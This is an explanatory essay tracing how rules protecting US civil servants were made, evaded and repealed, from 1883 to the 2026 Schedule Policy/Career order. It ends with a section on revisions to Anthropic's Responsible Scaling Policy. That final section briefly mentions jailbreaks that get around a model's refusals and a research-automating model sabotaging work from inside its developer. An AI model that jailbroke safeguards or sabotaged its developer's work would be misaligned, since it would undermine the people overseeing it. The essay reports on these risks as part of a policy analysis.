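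For most other breaches, the commission relied on investigation and publicity, because only the offender's superiors could dismiss him. In 1889 the commission found that the postmaster of Milwaukee had tampered with examination results to get the appointees he wanted. It recommended his removal, but Harrison let him resign. Two years later Theodore Roosevelt, then a commissioner, went to Baltimore during a Republican party election and found federal employees raising money for one of the factions. He recommended dismissing 25 people. Postmaster General John Wanamaker did not dismiss them, even after a House committee investigated and sided with Roosevelt.

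The commission's annual reports also named offices that had followed the letter of the rules but defeated their purpose. The customs rules covered only jobs that paid at least $900 a year, and an office could take a job out of the merit system by lowering its salary or changing its title. Moreira and Pérez quote the commission's account of the custom house at Burlington, Vermont, which had 21 jobs subject to examination when a new collector took over under Cleveland and only three by March 1888.

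Other officials went further than the rules required. The commission praised Leverett Saltonstall, the collector at Boston, for refusing to dismiss people from exempt jobs unless the reason would also have justified dismissal from a classified job.

The commission had a stake in showing that its work had succeeded. In 1897 it reported that examinations had cut the cost of collecting customs duties by about a quarter. Moreira and Pérez could not find a clear basis for this claim, and they note that total customs expenses were 8% higher in 1897 than in 1883, although prices had generally fallen.

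### Did examinations change the custom houses?

Moreira and Pérez tested the effects more carefully. In 1883 the law required examinations in the 11 customs districts that had at least fifty employees. The two economists compared these districts with smaller ones that had at least ten employees, before and after the change. If the two groups followed parallel trends until 1883 and then diverged, the examinations were the likely cause. They used personnel records from 1871 to 1893, financial records from 1874 to 1893, and census entries showing employees' previous occupations.

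The examinations brought in different people. Before 1883, fewer than one in ten new employees had come from a profession such as law or accounting. In jobs that now required an examination, that share rose by 9 percentage points relative to the smaller districts. The share who had previously done unskilled work or had no occupation fell by 11 points.

Employees also stayed longer under the reform. In the comparison districts, 47% of employees had left by the next government staff list, published two years later. The reform lowered this rate by 12.6 percentage points, or about 27%. Nearly all of the reduction appeared in the 1887 and 1891 lists, just after the presidency had changed parties. In other years the reform made no clear difference.

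These employees still had no general protection against dismissal, so the result supports the view of Grant's commission that examinations would reduce the temptation to dismiss people. But the result is an average. Some temptation remained, and a clerk whose chief wanted him gone had little protection.

Patronage also moved to jobs that were exempt from the examinations. Before 1883, fewer than 15% of employees in the eleven districts held the kinds of jobs that the new rules would exempt. The reform raised that share by 18 percentage points, and by 26 points among new hires. All of the increase came in jobs paying less than $900. Employment in exempt jobs rose by 62%, while employment in jobs that required an examination fell by about 20%, although the second estimate is less certain.

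Part of this shift could have happened without anyone evading the rules. If employees in the better-paid jobs stopped leaving, a larger share of new hires would be in low-paid ones. That would not explain why the total number of low-paid jobs grew so much. Moreira and Pérez think partisanship is a better explanation than well-meaning collectors wanting the freedom to choose their own staff, because turnover fell only when a new party took over.

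Moreira and Pérez found no significant change in the custom houses' spending, revenue or revenue collected per dollar spent. Their estimates are imprecise, and they could rule out only savings of more than 17% or revenue gains of more than 21%. They also could not measure whether customs officers cleared goods faster or applied the tariff more accurately. In the published version, *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (2024), they attribute the result mainly to the limited reach of the reform, which exempted low-paid jobs and the top managers from the examinations.

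### The post office results

The post office had no salary loophole, since the rules applied to all clerks and letter carriers in a classified office. Aneja and Xu studied the post office with records from 2,319 cities, comparing cities that entered the merit system with cities that had not yet done so. They treated the expansions of 1883 and 1893 as separate experiments. Their main measure was the number of letters that a post office sent toward the wrong city. Railway Mail Service staff counted these mistakes as they sorted the mail, so local post offices could not hide them.

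Errors fell by 15 to 20% in the cities that joined, and the pattern looked similar in both expansions. In a smaller group of cities with more detailed records, mail volume per carrier rose by 8 to 10%, and the cost of handling each item fell by 10 to 12%. Aneja and Xu found no sign that the post offices had hired significantly more staff or had less mail to deliver.

The gains in accuracy and productivity seem to owe more to employees staying longer than to better recruits. In a typical year 18% of postal workers left. The reform lowered that rate by 4.5 to 5 percentage points, mostly in presidential election years, when the gains were also largest. Patronage appointees became as likely to stay as employees who had passed an examination. Five years after an office came under the merit rules, half of its employees on average were still patronage appointees. The newcomers were similar to their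 predecessors in age, literacy and background, although the records contain little direct evidence of ability.

Aneja and Xu conclude that the reform worked mainly by limiting arbitrary dismissals. The cities that joined in 1883 had no general rule against such dismissals, so the more plausible explanation there is again that there was less to gain from dismissing people. Cities that joined in 1893 also came under Cleveland's ban on political dismissals in 1896 and McKinley's rule in 1897, so the study cannot separate the effect of examinations from that of those rules.

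The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Aneja and Xu point out that the postal estimates fall within the range the customs data allow, and both studies found that employees kept their jobs longer. Neither study could observe how often officers broke the rules, but turnover around elections probably would not have fallen so much if officials had ignored the merit system.

Aneja and Xu also looked for effects on the parties. Party newspapers depended on local party organizations for money and readers, and those organizations depended on federal jobs. Aneja and Xu estimate that the reform reduced the number of partisan newspapers per city by 0.16, or about 9% of the average of 1.87. They treat this result as suggestive, partly because they had newspaper data from only one election before the reform. If the effect is real, the merit system weakened the party organizations,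 which had the most reason to want it abolished.

### McKinley's retreat of 1899

Less than two years after adding the rule on dismissals, McKinley cut back the list of jobs the merit system covered. His order of May 29, 1899, exempted several groups from competitive examination, including many deputies of tax collectors and marshals. Employees like these had filed many lawsuits in 1897. Republicans had complained that Cleveland's extension had locked Democrats into the jobs.

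The administration said the order had removed around 4,000 positions from the merit rules, while the National Civil Service Reform League, the main reform organization, said about 10,000. They differed partly over how to count several thousand War Department jobs, which the order had moved from the commission's examinations to a registration system run by the department itself. The administration could say that these jobs were still under merit rules, but reformers could answer that an office examining its own recruits was close to what the Pendleton Act had meant to end.

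By either count, the retreat was serious but limited. Even 10,000 positions would have been roughly a tenth of the classified service, and the rest continued to grow with the government. McKinley could satisfy his supporters by giving back the jobs they cared about most and leaving the rules in place for everyone else. This was politically easier than defending all of Cleveland's extension or abandoning examinations as Grant had done.

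The order also showed that although Cleveland could give his appointees the protection of the rules by blanketing them in, he could not stop a successor from changing which jobs the rules covered. A deputy who lost his classified status could be dismissed without just cause, because the 1897 rule requiring it applied only to jobs "subject to competitive examination".

### Roosevelt's changes to the rule on dismissals

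Theodore Roosevelt became president in September 1901, after McKinley was assassinated. He had been a civil service commissioner for six years and knew the rules better than any president before him. The classified service more than doubled between 1901 and 1910, and the power to stop improper salary payments dates from his presidency. He also made it easier to dismiss employees in the classified service.

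In May 1902 Roosevelt defined "just cause" for dismissal, which McKinley had left undefined, as any cause, other than a merely political or religious one, that would promote the efficiency of the service. He added that the dismissing officer could choose whether to hold a trial or hear witnesses. The definition banned political dismissals more clearly, but a chief could meet it with almost any complaint about an employee's work.

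In 1905 Roosevelt went further and let the president or a department head remove an employee without notice if satisfied that the employee was inefficient or incapable. The official only had to put the cause in writing and file it, and could skip that step if the employee had misbehaved in front of him. This version was in force when Thomas O'Neil lost his customs job in 1907.

A sufficiently senior official could now dismiss an employee without giving him written charges or a chance to answer them. This was consistent with what Grant's commission had said in 1871, and Roosevelt could reasonably regard it as an improvement to the merit system. But it left employees least protected against the most powerful officials, and no court would provide the missing protection.

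### The Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912

The pressure to put the rule into a statute came largely from federal employees. Roosevelt had forbidden them to lobby Congress for higher pay or other legislation except through their departments, and Taft kept a similar ban. Those who disobeyed could lose their jobs. Postal workers called these orders "gag rules". Railway mail clerks wanted to complain that the wooden cars in which they sorted the mail broke apart in accidents, but the officials who received their complaints could also dismiss them.

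The postal unions and the American Federation of Labor took the issue to Congress. Representative James Lloyd of Missouri and Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin were the main sponsors of a bill, and Congress attached the bill's provisions to the Post Office spending act of August 24, 1912, which Taft signed.

The Act allowed the removal of a classified employee only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of said service", which was Roosevelt's standard almost word for word. But Congress restored the procedure he had let department heads skip. An employee had to receive written notice, a copy of the charges and a reasonable time to answer in writing. The reasons for the removal and the employee's answer went into the department's records. The Act also confirmed federal workers' right to petition Congress and let postal employees join unions that did not commit them to strike.

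Congress let the officer who wanted to remove an employee decide whether to hold a hearing, and the department still judged whether the cause was good enough. Moreira and Pérez credit the Act with making federal jobs more secure, but its biggest legal change was that a president now needed Congress to change the law to dispense with the notice or the written answer. Before the Act, Roosevelt had rewritten McKinley's rule twice in four years.

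Grant complained in 1874 that nobody gave the merit rules positive support. By 1912, more than 200,000 people held classified positions, and the postal workers among them had unions that could press Congress to protect their jobs.

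## Courts that enforce an agency's own rules, and the 2026 order removing job protections

The 1912 Act protected only employees in the classified service. Other executive-branch employees still depended on rules that presidents and departments had written for themselves. Since 1897, most judges had treated such rules as instructions that only a superior could enforce, but in the 1950s the Supreme Court began to enforce them.

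### The Accardi principle

The first case concerned Joseph Accardi, who had entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa and did not dispute that the government could deport him. He asked for a suspension of deportation, which Congress had left to the attorney general's discretion. The attorney general's own regulations gave that decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals and required it to use its own judgment. According to Accardi, before the board turned him down, the attorney general circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, and Accardi's name was on it.

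In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Accardi should have a hearing on this claim. The attorney general could have kept the decision for himself, but the Court wrote that an attorney general with such regulations in force "denies himself the right to sidestep the Board or dictate its decision". The dissenters thought Accardi had nothing for a court to protect, because he was asking for a favor the attorney general was free to refuse. Judges had told dismissed clerks much the same in the 1890s.

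The "Accardi principle," as lawyers now call it, requires an agency to follow its own regulations while they are in force. It entitled Accardi to a fair procedure but did not guarantee the result he wanted. At his hearing, board members testified that they had made up their own minds. The trial judge believed them, and the Supreme Court let that finding stand in 1955.

### Two dismissed employees who won

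Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed John Service, a diplomat and China specialist, in December 1951. Congress had given the secretary "absolute discretion" to dismiss any State Department employee when he thought it advisable in the national interest. But in loyalty and security cases, the department's own regulations allowed the secretary to dismiss someone only if a senior deputy had recommended it, and only after considering the full record. The deputy had cleared Service, but Acheson dismissed him because a separate government board had found reasonable doubt about his loyalty. Acheson did not study the record himself.

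In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), the Supreme Court unanimously held Service's dismissal invalid. Acheson did not have to adopt the stricter rules, but he had to follow them until they were changed. The decision went well beyond the 1906 ruling that won the Boise stenographer Wickersham his back pay, because the official who suspended Wickersham had no power of his own to do so, while Acheson had as much power as Congress could give him.

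Lower courts had to adjust after the Supreme Court decided Service's case. Four months later, the Court set aside a Court of Claims ruling against a probationary War Department employee. The Court of Claims had treated personnel regulations only as guidance for officials.

William Vitarelli had even less protection than Service. He was an Interior Department education specialist in Palau, which the United States then governed, and the secretary could have dismissed him without giving a reason. Instead, in 1954, the department accused him of sympathizing with Communists and held a security hearing. Its regulations required specific charges, relevant questions and a chance to cross-examine witnesses. The department called no witnesses, and its officials questioned Vitarelli at length about his political and religious opinions.

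The Supreme Court held in *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959) that the Secretary of the Interior was "bound by the regulations which he himself had promulgated". After Vitarelli sued, the department issued a second dismissal notice that didn't mention national security. Four justices thought this was a valid dismissal in its own right. The other five saw it as an attempt to repair the first one and ordered the department to reinstate him, but they said the secretary could still use any lawful power he had to dismiss Vitarelli later.

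### Repeal and disclaimers

The Accardi principle protects people only while the agency's rule exists. The Supreme Court said so in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which concerned a regulation guaranteeing the independence of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general could have revoked the regulation but had not, and the Court wrote that "so long as this regulation is extant it has the force of law".

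A rule's form affects how hard it is to repeal. An agency that wants to change a regulation usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its decision, and opponents can challenge the explanation in court. A president can replace an executive order by signing another.

Presidents can also try to keep their orders out of court by including a disclaimer. Many executive orders have ended with one since at least the early 1980s. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the order of June 3, 2026, contains a typical disclaimer, which bars anyone from using the order to claim a right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. Courts usually apply such clauses as written. McKinley's 1897 order had no disclaimer, so judges had to decide whether it gave employees a right.

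### The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978

Most federal employees no longer need the Accardi principle to challenge a dismissal because they can rely on a statute. Congress gave veterans a right to appeal to the Civil Service Commission in 1944 and made the commission's decisions binding on agencies in 1948. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 replaced these veterans' laws, along with the 1912 Act and several executive orders, with a single system. It also abolished the commission, and the new Office of Personnel Management (OPM) took over writing personnel regulations while the Merit Systems Protection Board took over appeals.

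Under the 1978 Act, an agency can dismiss a covered employee "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", a standard that dates to Theodore Roosevelt's 1902 order. The agency must first give the employee notice and a chance to respond. The employee can appeal a dismissal to the board, and then to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

Congress exempted jobs from these protections if the president, OPM or an agency head has placed them outside the competitive service (the modern name for the classified service) and found them to have a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Employees in these jobs have few other legal remedies. In *United States v. Fausto* (1988), the Supreme Court held that employees whom the Act excluded from its appeals system could not get the same review from another court. Congress responded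 in 1990 by extending the protections to most employees outside the competitive service, but kept the exception for policy jobs.

In *Roth v. Brownell* (1954), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency had to follow the 1912 procedures before taking an employee out of the competitive service, even if it did so by reclassifying the job. That ruling might have stopped a president from moving people into the exception against their will. But OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) points out that the 1978 Act repealed the wording the court had relied on.

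### Schedule F and its repeal

For four decades, administrations used the exception only for political appointees, who expect to leave with the president who chose them. In October 2020 President Donald Trump issued an order that applied it to career employees. The order created a category, Schedule F, for policy jobs that do not normally change hands when a new president takes office. Agencies were to list these jobs and ask OPM to move them there. Employees in those jobs would then lose the 1978 Act's procedures and their right to appeal.

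Trump lost the election two weeks later, and no agency moved any jobs before he left office. President Joe Biden revoked the order in January 2021, three months after Trump signed it.

A union of federal employees then asked OPM for a regulation that would stop a future president from bringing Schedule F back. The agency finished it in April 2024. OPM's *Upholding Civil Service Protections and Merit System Principles* (2024) had three main parts:

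- **A definition.** The words "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" would refer only to political appointees. OPM maintained that this was what Congress had meant and how the government had long read the exception.
- **A procedure.** Agencies had to follow set steps before moving jobs out of the competitive service. Employees could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board if a forced move threatened to take away their rights.
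- **A guarantee.** Employees who had earned protection against dismissal would keep it after a forced move.

OPM conceded that the regulation could not prevent a president from creating new categories of jobs or moving employees into them. Nextgov's *OPM issues its final rule for Schedule F protections* (2024) reports that administration officials called the regulation the strongest protection the White House could provide and said they would welcome legislation. They expected a later administration to have to justify any replacement.

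### How the second Trump administration undid the 2024 regulation

Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and reinstated his 2020 order the same day under a new name, Schedule Policy/Career. He also declared the definition and the procedure in the 2024 regulation "inoperative and without effect". He could do this because OPM had issued those two parts using presidential powers that earlier presidents had delegated to it.

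The guarantee was harder to remove. OPM had issued it as a regulation, using its own rulemaking power under the 1978 Act, so the agency had to go through the full process to change it. OPM published a proposal in April 2025 and received 40,500 comments, 94% of them opposed. The final rule took effect on March 9, 2026, more than thirteen months after Trump's order. Unions and a group representing public employees filed an updated legal challenge five days before it took effect, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons*.

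The new order also gave the president, rather than OPM, the final decision on which jobs to move. That may make the moves harder to challenge, because the law that lets courts review agency decisions does not apply to the president's own decisions.

Trump made the first transfers on June 3, 2026. The order came with a 229-page list of jobs and justified the transfers as "necessary and warranted by conditions of good administration". The wording echoes the clause in the Pendleton Act that allowed exceptions to its principles. In both cases, Congress let the president make exceptions to a rule he could not repeal.

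OPM's director, Kupor (2026), told agencies in a memo, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, that anyone in a listed job had moved into the new category on the day of the order. Agencies had a week to notify those employees. The accompanying guidance included a sample termination notice.

### Who lost protection

*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar 2026) reports that the order covered about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions. That is less than half of one percent of the 2.2 million career employees OPM counted in 2024, whereas McKinley removed at least 4% of the classified service from the merit rules in 1899. But Trump's order applied to much more senior jobs, with about 97% of the positions at or above the highest grade of the general pay scale.

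The effect varied between agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, had 137 positions on the list and a staff of 518, while the Department of Agriculture had 81 and a staff of more than 74,000. The list included many managers in procurement, budgeting and personnel, as well as epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Bednar, a law professor who opposes the policy, doubts that many of these people make policy in the sense Congress intended.

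The administration originally estimated that it would move about 50,000 employees. Bednar suspects that it started with senior staff because they fit the statute's wording best and would give it a stronger case in court. More transfers may follow. Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that by August the department was looking for more jobs to convert.

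### The arguments over the new category

OPM argues that an elected president cannot carry out his program if he cannot remove the people who shape it. In research OPM cites, only 41% of supervisors were confident they could remove an employee for serious misconduct, and 26% for poor performance. The Department of Health and Human Services told OPM that it had about 90,000 employees and had dismissed five, four and seven tenured employees for poor performance in three successive years.

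Critics replied that the surveys measured how supervisors felt and did not show how many employees performed badly. They also pointed out that the research was not about the senior staff the policy targets. The low dismissal figures suggest that the procedures deter managers, but they do not show that senior policy staff are the problem. In 2024 OPM itself had defended job protection for such staff, arguing that they give more honest advice when they do not fear losing their jobs.

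The first of two main legal disputes is whether Congress meant the exception to cover career employees. The text supports the administration because it refers to the character of the job and does not mention political appointees, but forty years of narrower practice support the administration's opponents. The second dispute is about due process, the constitutional rule that the government must follow a fair procedure before taking someone's property. Courts have treated a secure government job as a kind of property, so Bednar thinks employees have a serious argument that the president cannot remove that security without notice and a hearing. Several unions and other groups have sued on these and other grounds.

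Hsu (2026), in *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*, reported that these 8,000 employees can now lose their jobs "for any reason". Trump's orders forbid dismissal for some reasons, including party affiliation and whistleblowing, and require agencies to adopt internal policies against such dismissals. But OPM acknowledges that the statute banning such dismissals does not cover jobs in the new category. An employee dismissed for supporting the wrong party would have to rely on a president's instruction to his subordinates, much as Charles Taylor did in Indiana in 1897.

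Such an employee would have one argument that Taylor lacked, based on the First Amendment. Since *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court has held that the amendment protects most public employees from dismissal over their politics. But the Court makes an exception for some policymaking jobs, and the June order puts all 8,000 employees in jobs of that kind.

### Dismissals under Article II

The June order relied on an exception that Congress had written. In other dismissals, the administration has argued that it needs no such exception because Article II of the Constitution gives the president the executive power and Congress cannot restrict his control over certain officials.

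The Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey by email on July 16, 2025, after she had worked for nearly ten years as a federal prosecutor in Manhattan. The email cited Article II of the Constitution and gave no cause. She sued, alleging that she was fired for her supposed politics or because her father is James Comey, a former FBI director and longtime opponent of Trump.

The government first pointed to a statute that makes every assistant US attorney "subject to removal by the Attorney General". It argued that if the 1978 Act limited that power, the limit was unconstitutional, because prosecutors exercise powers that belong to the president alone.

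Some recent Supreme Court decisions help the government. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026, the Court held that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, according to Epstein Becker Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term*. The Court drew on James Madison's 1789 argument that even "the lowest officers" should depend on the president, who depends on the public. The administration also relies on *Seila Law*, a 2020 decision that narrowly described *United States v. Perkins*, the naval cadet's case of 1886. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, calls that description the backbone of the claim that senior career officials must be removable at will.

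On October 26, 2026, Judge Jesse Furman ruled for Comey in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*. He found that the attorney general had the power to remove prosecutors, but that the 1978 Act limited how and why she could use it, and that the government had not followed the Act. On the constitutional question, Furman distinguished the heads of agencies from "inferior officers", whose appointment Congress can assign to a department head. He wrote that for nearly two centuries the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to restrict the removal of inferior officers, and that a lower court could not set those precedents aside.

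Furman also answered Madison's point about the chain of command. In a passage quoted by Mitchell (2026), in *YES!!! Court Rules that Firing of Maurene Comey was Illegal!*, he limited Congress's power to officers who report to someone the president can remove at will, so the president could still dismiss the attorney general if she failed to supervise her prosecutors.

Furman awarded Comey back pay and retroactive reinstatement up to December 20, 2025. He inferred that she had accepted another job by then. The Justice Department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026). Furman relied partly on his duty to follow precedent, but the Supreme Court can overturn its own decisions, so his ruling is weaker evidence of what the justices would do.

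Other judges have faced the same argument. In a ruling that Lawfare discusses, Judge Nachmanoff asked whether a limit on removing an inferior officer stopped the president from performing his constitutional duty, and answered with "a clear 'no'". Chuzi (2026), a lawyer for dismissed employees, argues in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* that such rulings matter to other career employees who received similar letters.

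A case about immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department and are not part of the independent judiciary, has gone further up the court system. Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch have asked the Federal Circuit to overturn a Merit Systems Protection Board decision. They argue in their *Corrected Opening Brief* (2026) that Congress may regulate the removal of inferior officers and that a ruling for the government would "unleash chaos". Harold Craig Becker supported them on behalf of several unions in *Corrected Brief of Amici Curiae Labor Organizations* (2026).

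Three judges normally hear such an appeal, but in June the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear this one (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). The outcome could affect employees across the government because the court reviews the board's decisions nationwide.

In early December 2026, another judge let a dismissed immigration judge continue a lawsuit challenging the Article II dismissal, according to *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026). The ruling did not settle whether the dismissal was lawful.

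### What it took to undo each rule

The rules in this dispute differ mainly in who has the power to remove them.

| Rule | Authority behind it | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 definition of policy jobs, and procedure for moving them | The president's power, delegated to OPM | A presidential order, which took effect the same day |
| 2024 guarantee that employees keep their protection after a move | OPM's power under the 1978 Act | A new regulation, which took more than thirteen months |
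| Ban on political dismissals in the new category | Presidential orders | Another presidential order |
| Cause, notice and appeal for most employees | The 1978 Act, as amended in 1990 | An act of Congress, or a ruling that the protections are unconstitutional |

Court enforcement made a difference even when an agency could repeal its own rule. Acheson could not set aside the State Department's regulations for one awkward case without first changing them for everyone and taking responsibility for the change. The 2024 guarantee similarly required the administration to publish its plans, answer objections and wait, which gave unions time to prepare their lawsuits. But neither the guarantee nor the overwhelming opposition in the comments changed the administration's decision.

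The 1978 Act has been more durable because no president can repeal it. Trump instead used the exception to reduce the number of people the Act covers, and argued in court that it could not bind him in cases like Comey's. In June 2026, about 8,000 employees lost the Act's protections against dismissal, although its wording on dismissals did not change.

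## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023–2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and amended it eight times over the next three years. It can amend the policy with its own board's approval. No other AI developer has kept a safety framework as long, so the policy is the best available record of how such a company treats its own rules.

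### The promise to pause

The 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable models, such as one that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it understood the risks better.

According to the policy wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaces its ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic repeated the promise in later versions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing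 catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

The condition concerned Anthropic's own models and safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the earlier promise applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". But Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached a level, and it had not yet settled which safeguards it would wait for at ASL-4 and above.

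The pause clause was meant to change developers' behavior long before anyone had to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, lists the first goal as getting developers to work urgently on safeguards. For example, a team has a reason to build a filter early if it knows that a launch depends on the filter working.

### Nine versions in three years

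The last column of this table is a judgment of how each change affected the company's duties. Several amendments tightened one part of the policy and loosened another.

| Version | Effective | Main changes | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Safety levels and pause clause | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Longer gap between tests; general standards in place of detailed ones; new threshold for AI research; more internal review | Mixed, looser on testing |
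| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI-research threshold split in two; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | More insiders left out of the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No general duty to pause; public roadmap and risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer AI-research threshold; statement that the company may always pause | Clearer |
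| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons; new rules for reports on single models | Hard to classify |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrower AI-research threshold; fewer staff see complete risk reports; company must disclose redactions | Mostly looser |

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on its policy page.

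Version 2.0 shows why it can be hard to judge whether a revision makes a policy stricter or looser. The first policy required testers to use 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities. The second required them to match the effort a potential attacker would make. The new standard is closer to the actual risk, since an attacker would not stop at 1%, but it is much harder for an outsider to check. By contrast, McKinley's 1897 demand for written charges made the civil-service rule easier to check. Version 2.0 also required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was well short of a threshold, rather than only run a fixed list of tests.

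### The tests that finished three days late

When Anthropic issued version 2.0, it also reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four failures to meet the full letter of it. Anthropic (2026) has kept the list in its public log of updates:

- It finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomous ability, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first.
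- In some tests it left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one subject area it did not design the tests to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold gap in scale between the model and a dangerous one.

The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. It said the three extra days let its teams draw more out of the models and get better results, which is believable.

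Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Under the new rule, the tests that were three days late would have been almost three months early. Anthropic said the shorter deadline had pushed its teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. That is a sensible reason for a longer interval, but a week's grace would have covered the overrun. A model can now improve for twice as long between full rounds of testing, though a second trigger limits how much. The company must also test again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.

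Anthropic changed or clarified the policy in response to three of the four failures, and it started tracking the gaps in the weak testing methods. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and needed to keep better track of whether it was following them.

The company deserves some credit for the disclosure. An outsider would have had almost no chance of discovering that a round of internal tests had ended a few days late, and the company gained nothing obvious by admitting it.

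### The insiders left out in May 2025

The ASL-3 security standard protects a model's weights from theft. It already excluded potential thieves who were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a foreign government has recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 of the policy widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a change that Anthropic made in a footnote and called minor.

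The amendment, which narrowed the ASL-3 standard, took effect on May 14, 2025, at about the time the company first had to meet that standard. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, dates the first use of ASL-3 safeguards to the same month, so the two events were at most 17 days apart.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the dangers that could trigger ASL-3. With chemical and biological weapons, it worried most about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to result from a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. With models that automate AI research, it saw the main danger as sabotage by the model from inside the company, which does not require theft.

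These arguments are reasonable, but they do not explain the timing. Anthropic had already considered which attackers the standard should cover when it wrote version 2.0, seven months earlier. Its security staff may have learned only while building the protections how much it would take to stop a skilled employee and how little that would improve security. Or the company may have been unable to meet the old requirement in time. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the amendment meant that no one had to determine whether Anthropic was in breach.

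### What replaced the pause clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a complete rewrite, and the company has kept its structure through version 3.4. For each of four capability thresholds, the policy now lists in one column what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and in another what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second column unilaterally.

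The difference is clearest for the threshold on automated research, which covers AI systems that could replace or dramatically speed up top research teams. The industry recommendations describe how safe the result should be. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that not even its own chief executive could misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan mostly describes work the company will do, such as running ambitious security research projects, keeping central logs of all critical development work, testing its models for bad intentions and getting better at finding jailbreaks.

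A duty to hold back survives in an appendix about competitors. It depends on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic uses for a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. The appendix covers three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
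- **All the relevant competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every developer with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until it at least matches their level of protection.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it for about the same effort or less, it will try hard to match it, but it need not delay anything.

Anthropic has no duty to pause when a close competitor's safeguards are weak or unknown, although that is when it would have the most to lose by pausing. The duty begins only when there is clear or strong evidence about other companies, so Anthropic may also continue when the evidence is uncertain. It admits that it will often lack enough information to know whether a situation applies. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

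### The roadmap and the risk reports

Anthropic has replaced the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. It describes these as public goals that it will openly grade itself on, not hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

Anthropic has met some of these goals. By April 2026 it had launched the security research projects and finished a study of its data-retention rules. Another goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal itself, and it also designed and graded the test, which compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters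 between April and September.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must describe the dangers the company's models pose, the safeguards in place and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company must then keep each safeguard as described or report the change. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

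The policy requires outside experts to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They see a nearly unredacted report and can criticize it publicly if they leave out confidential details.

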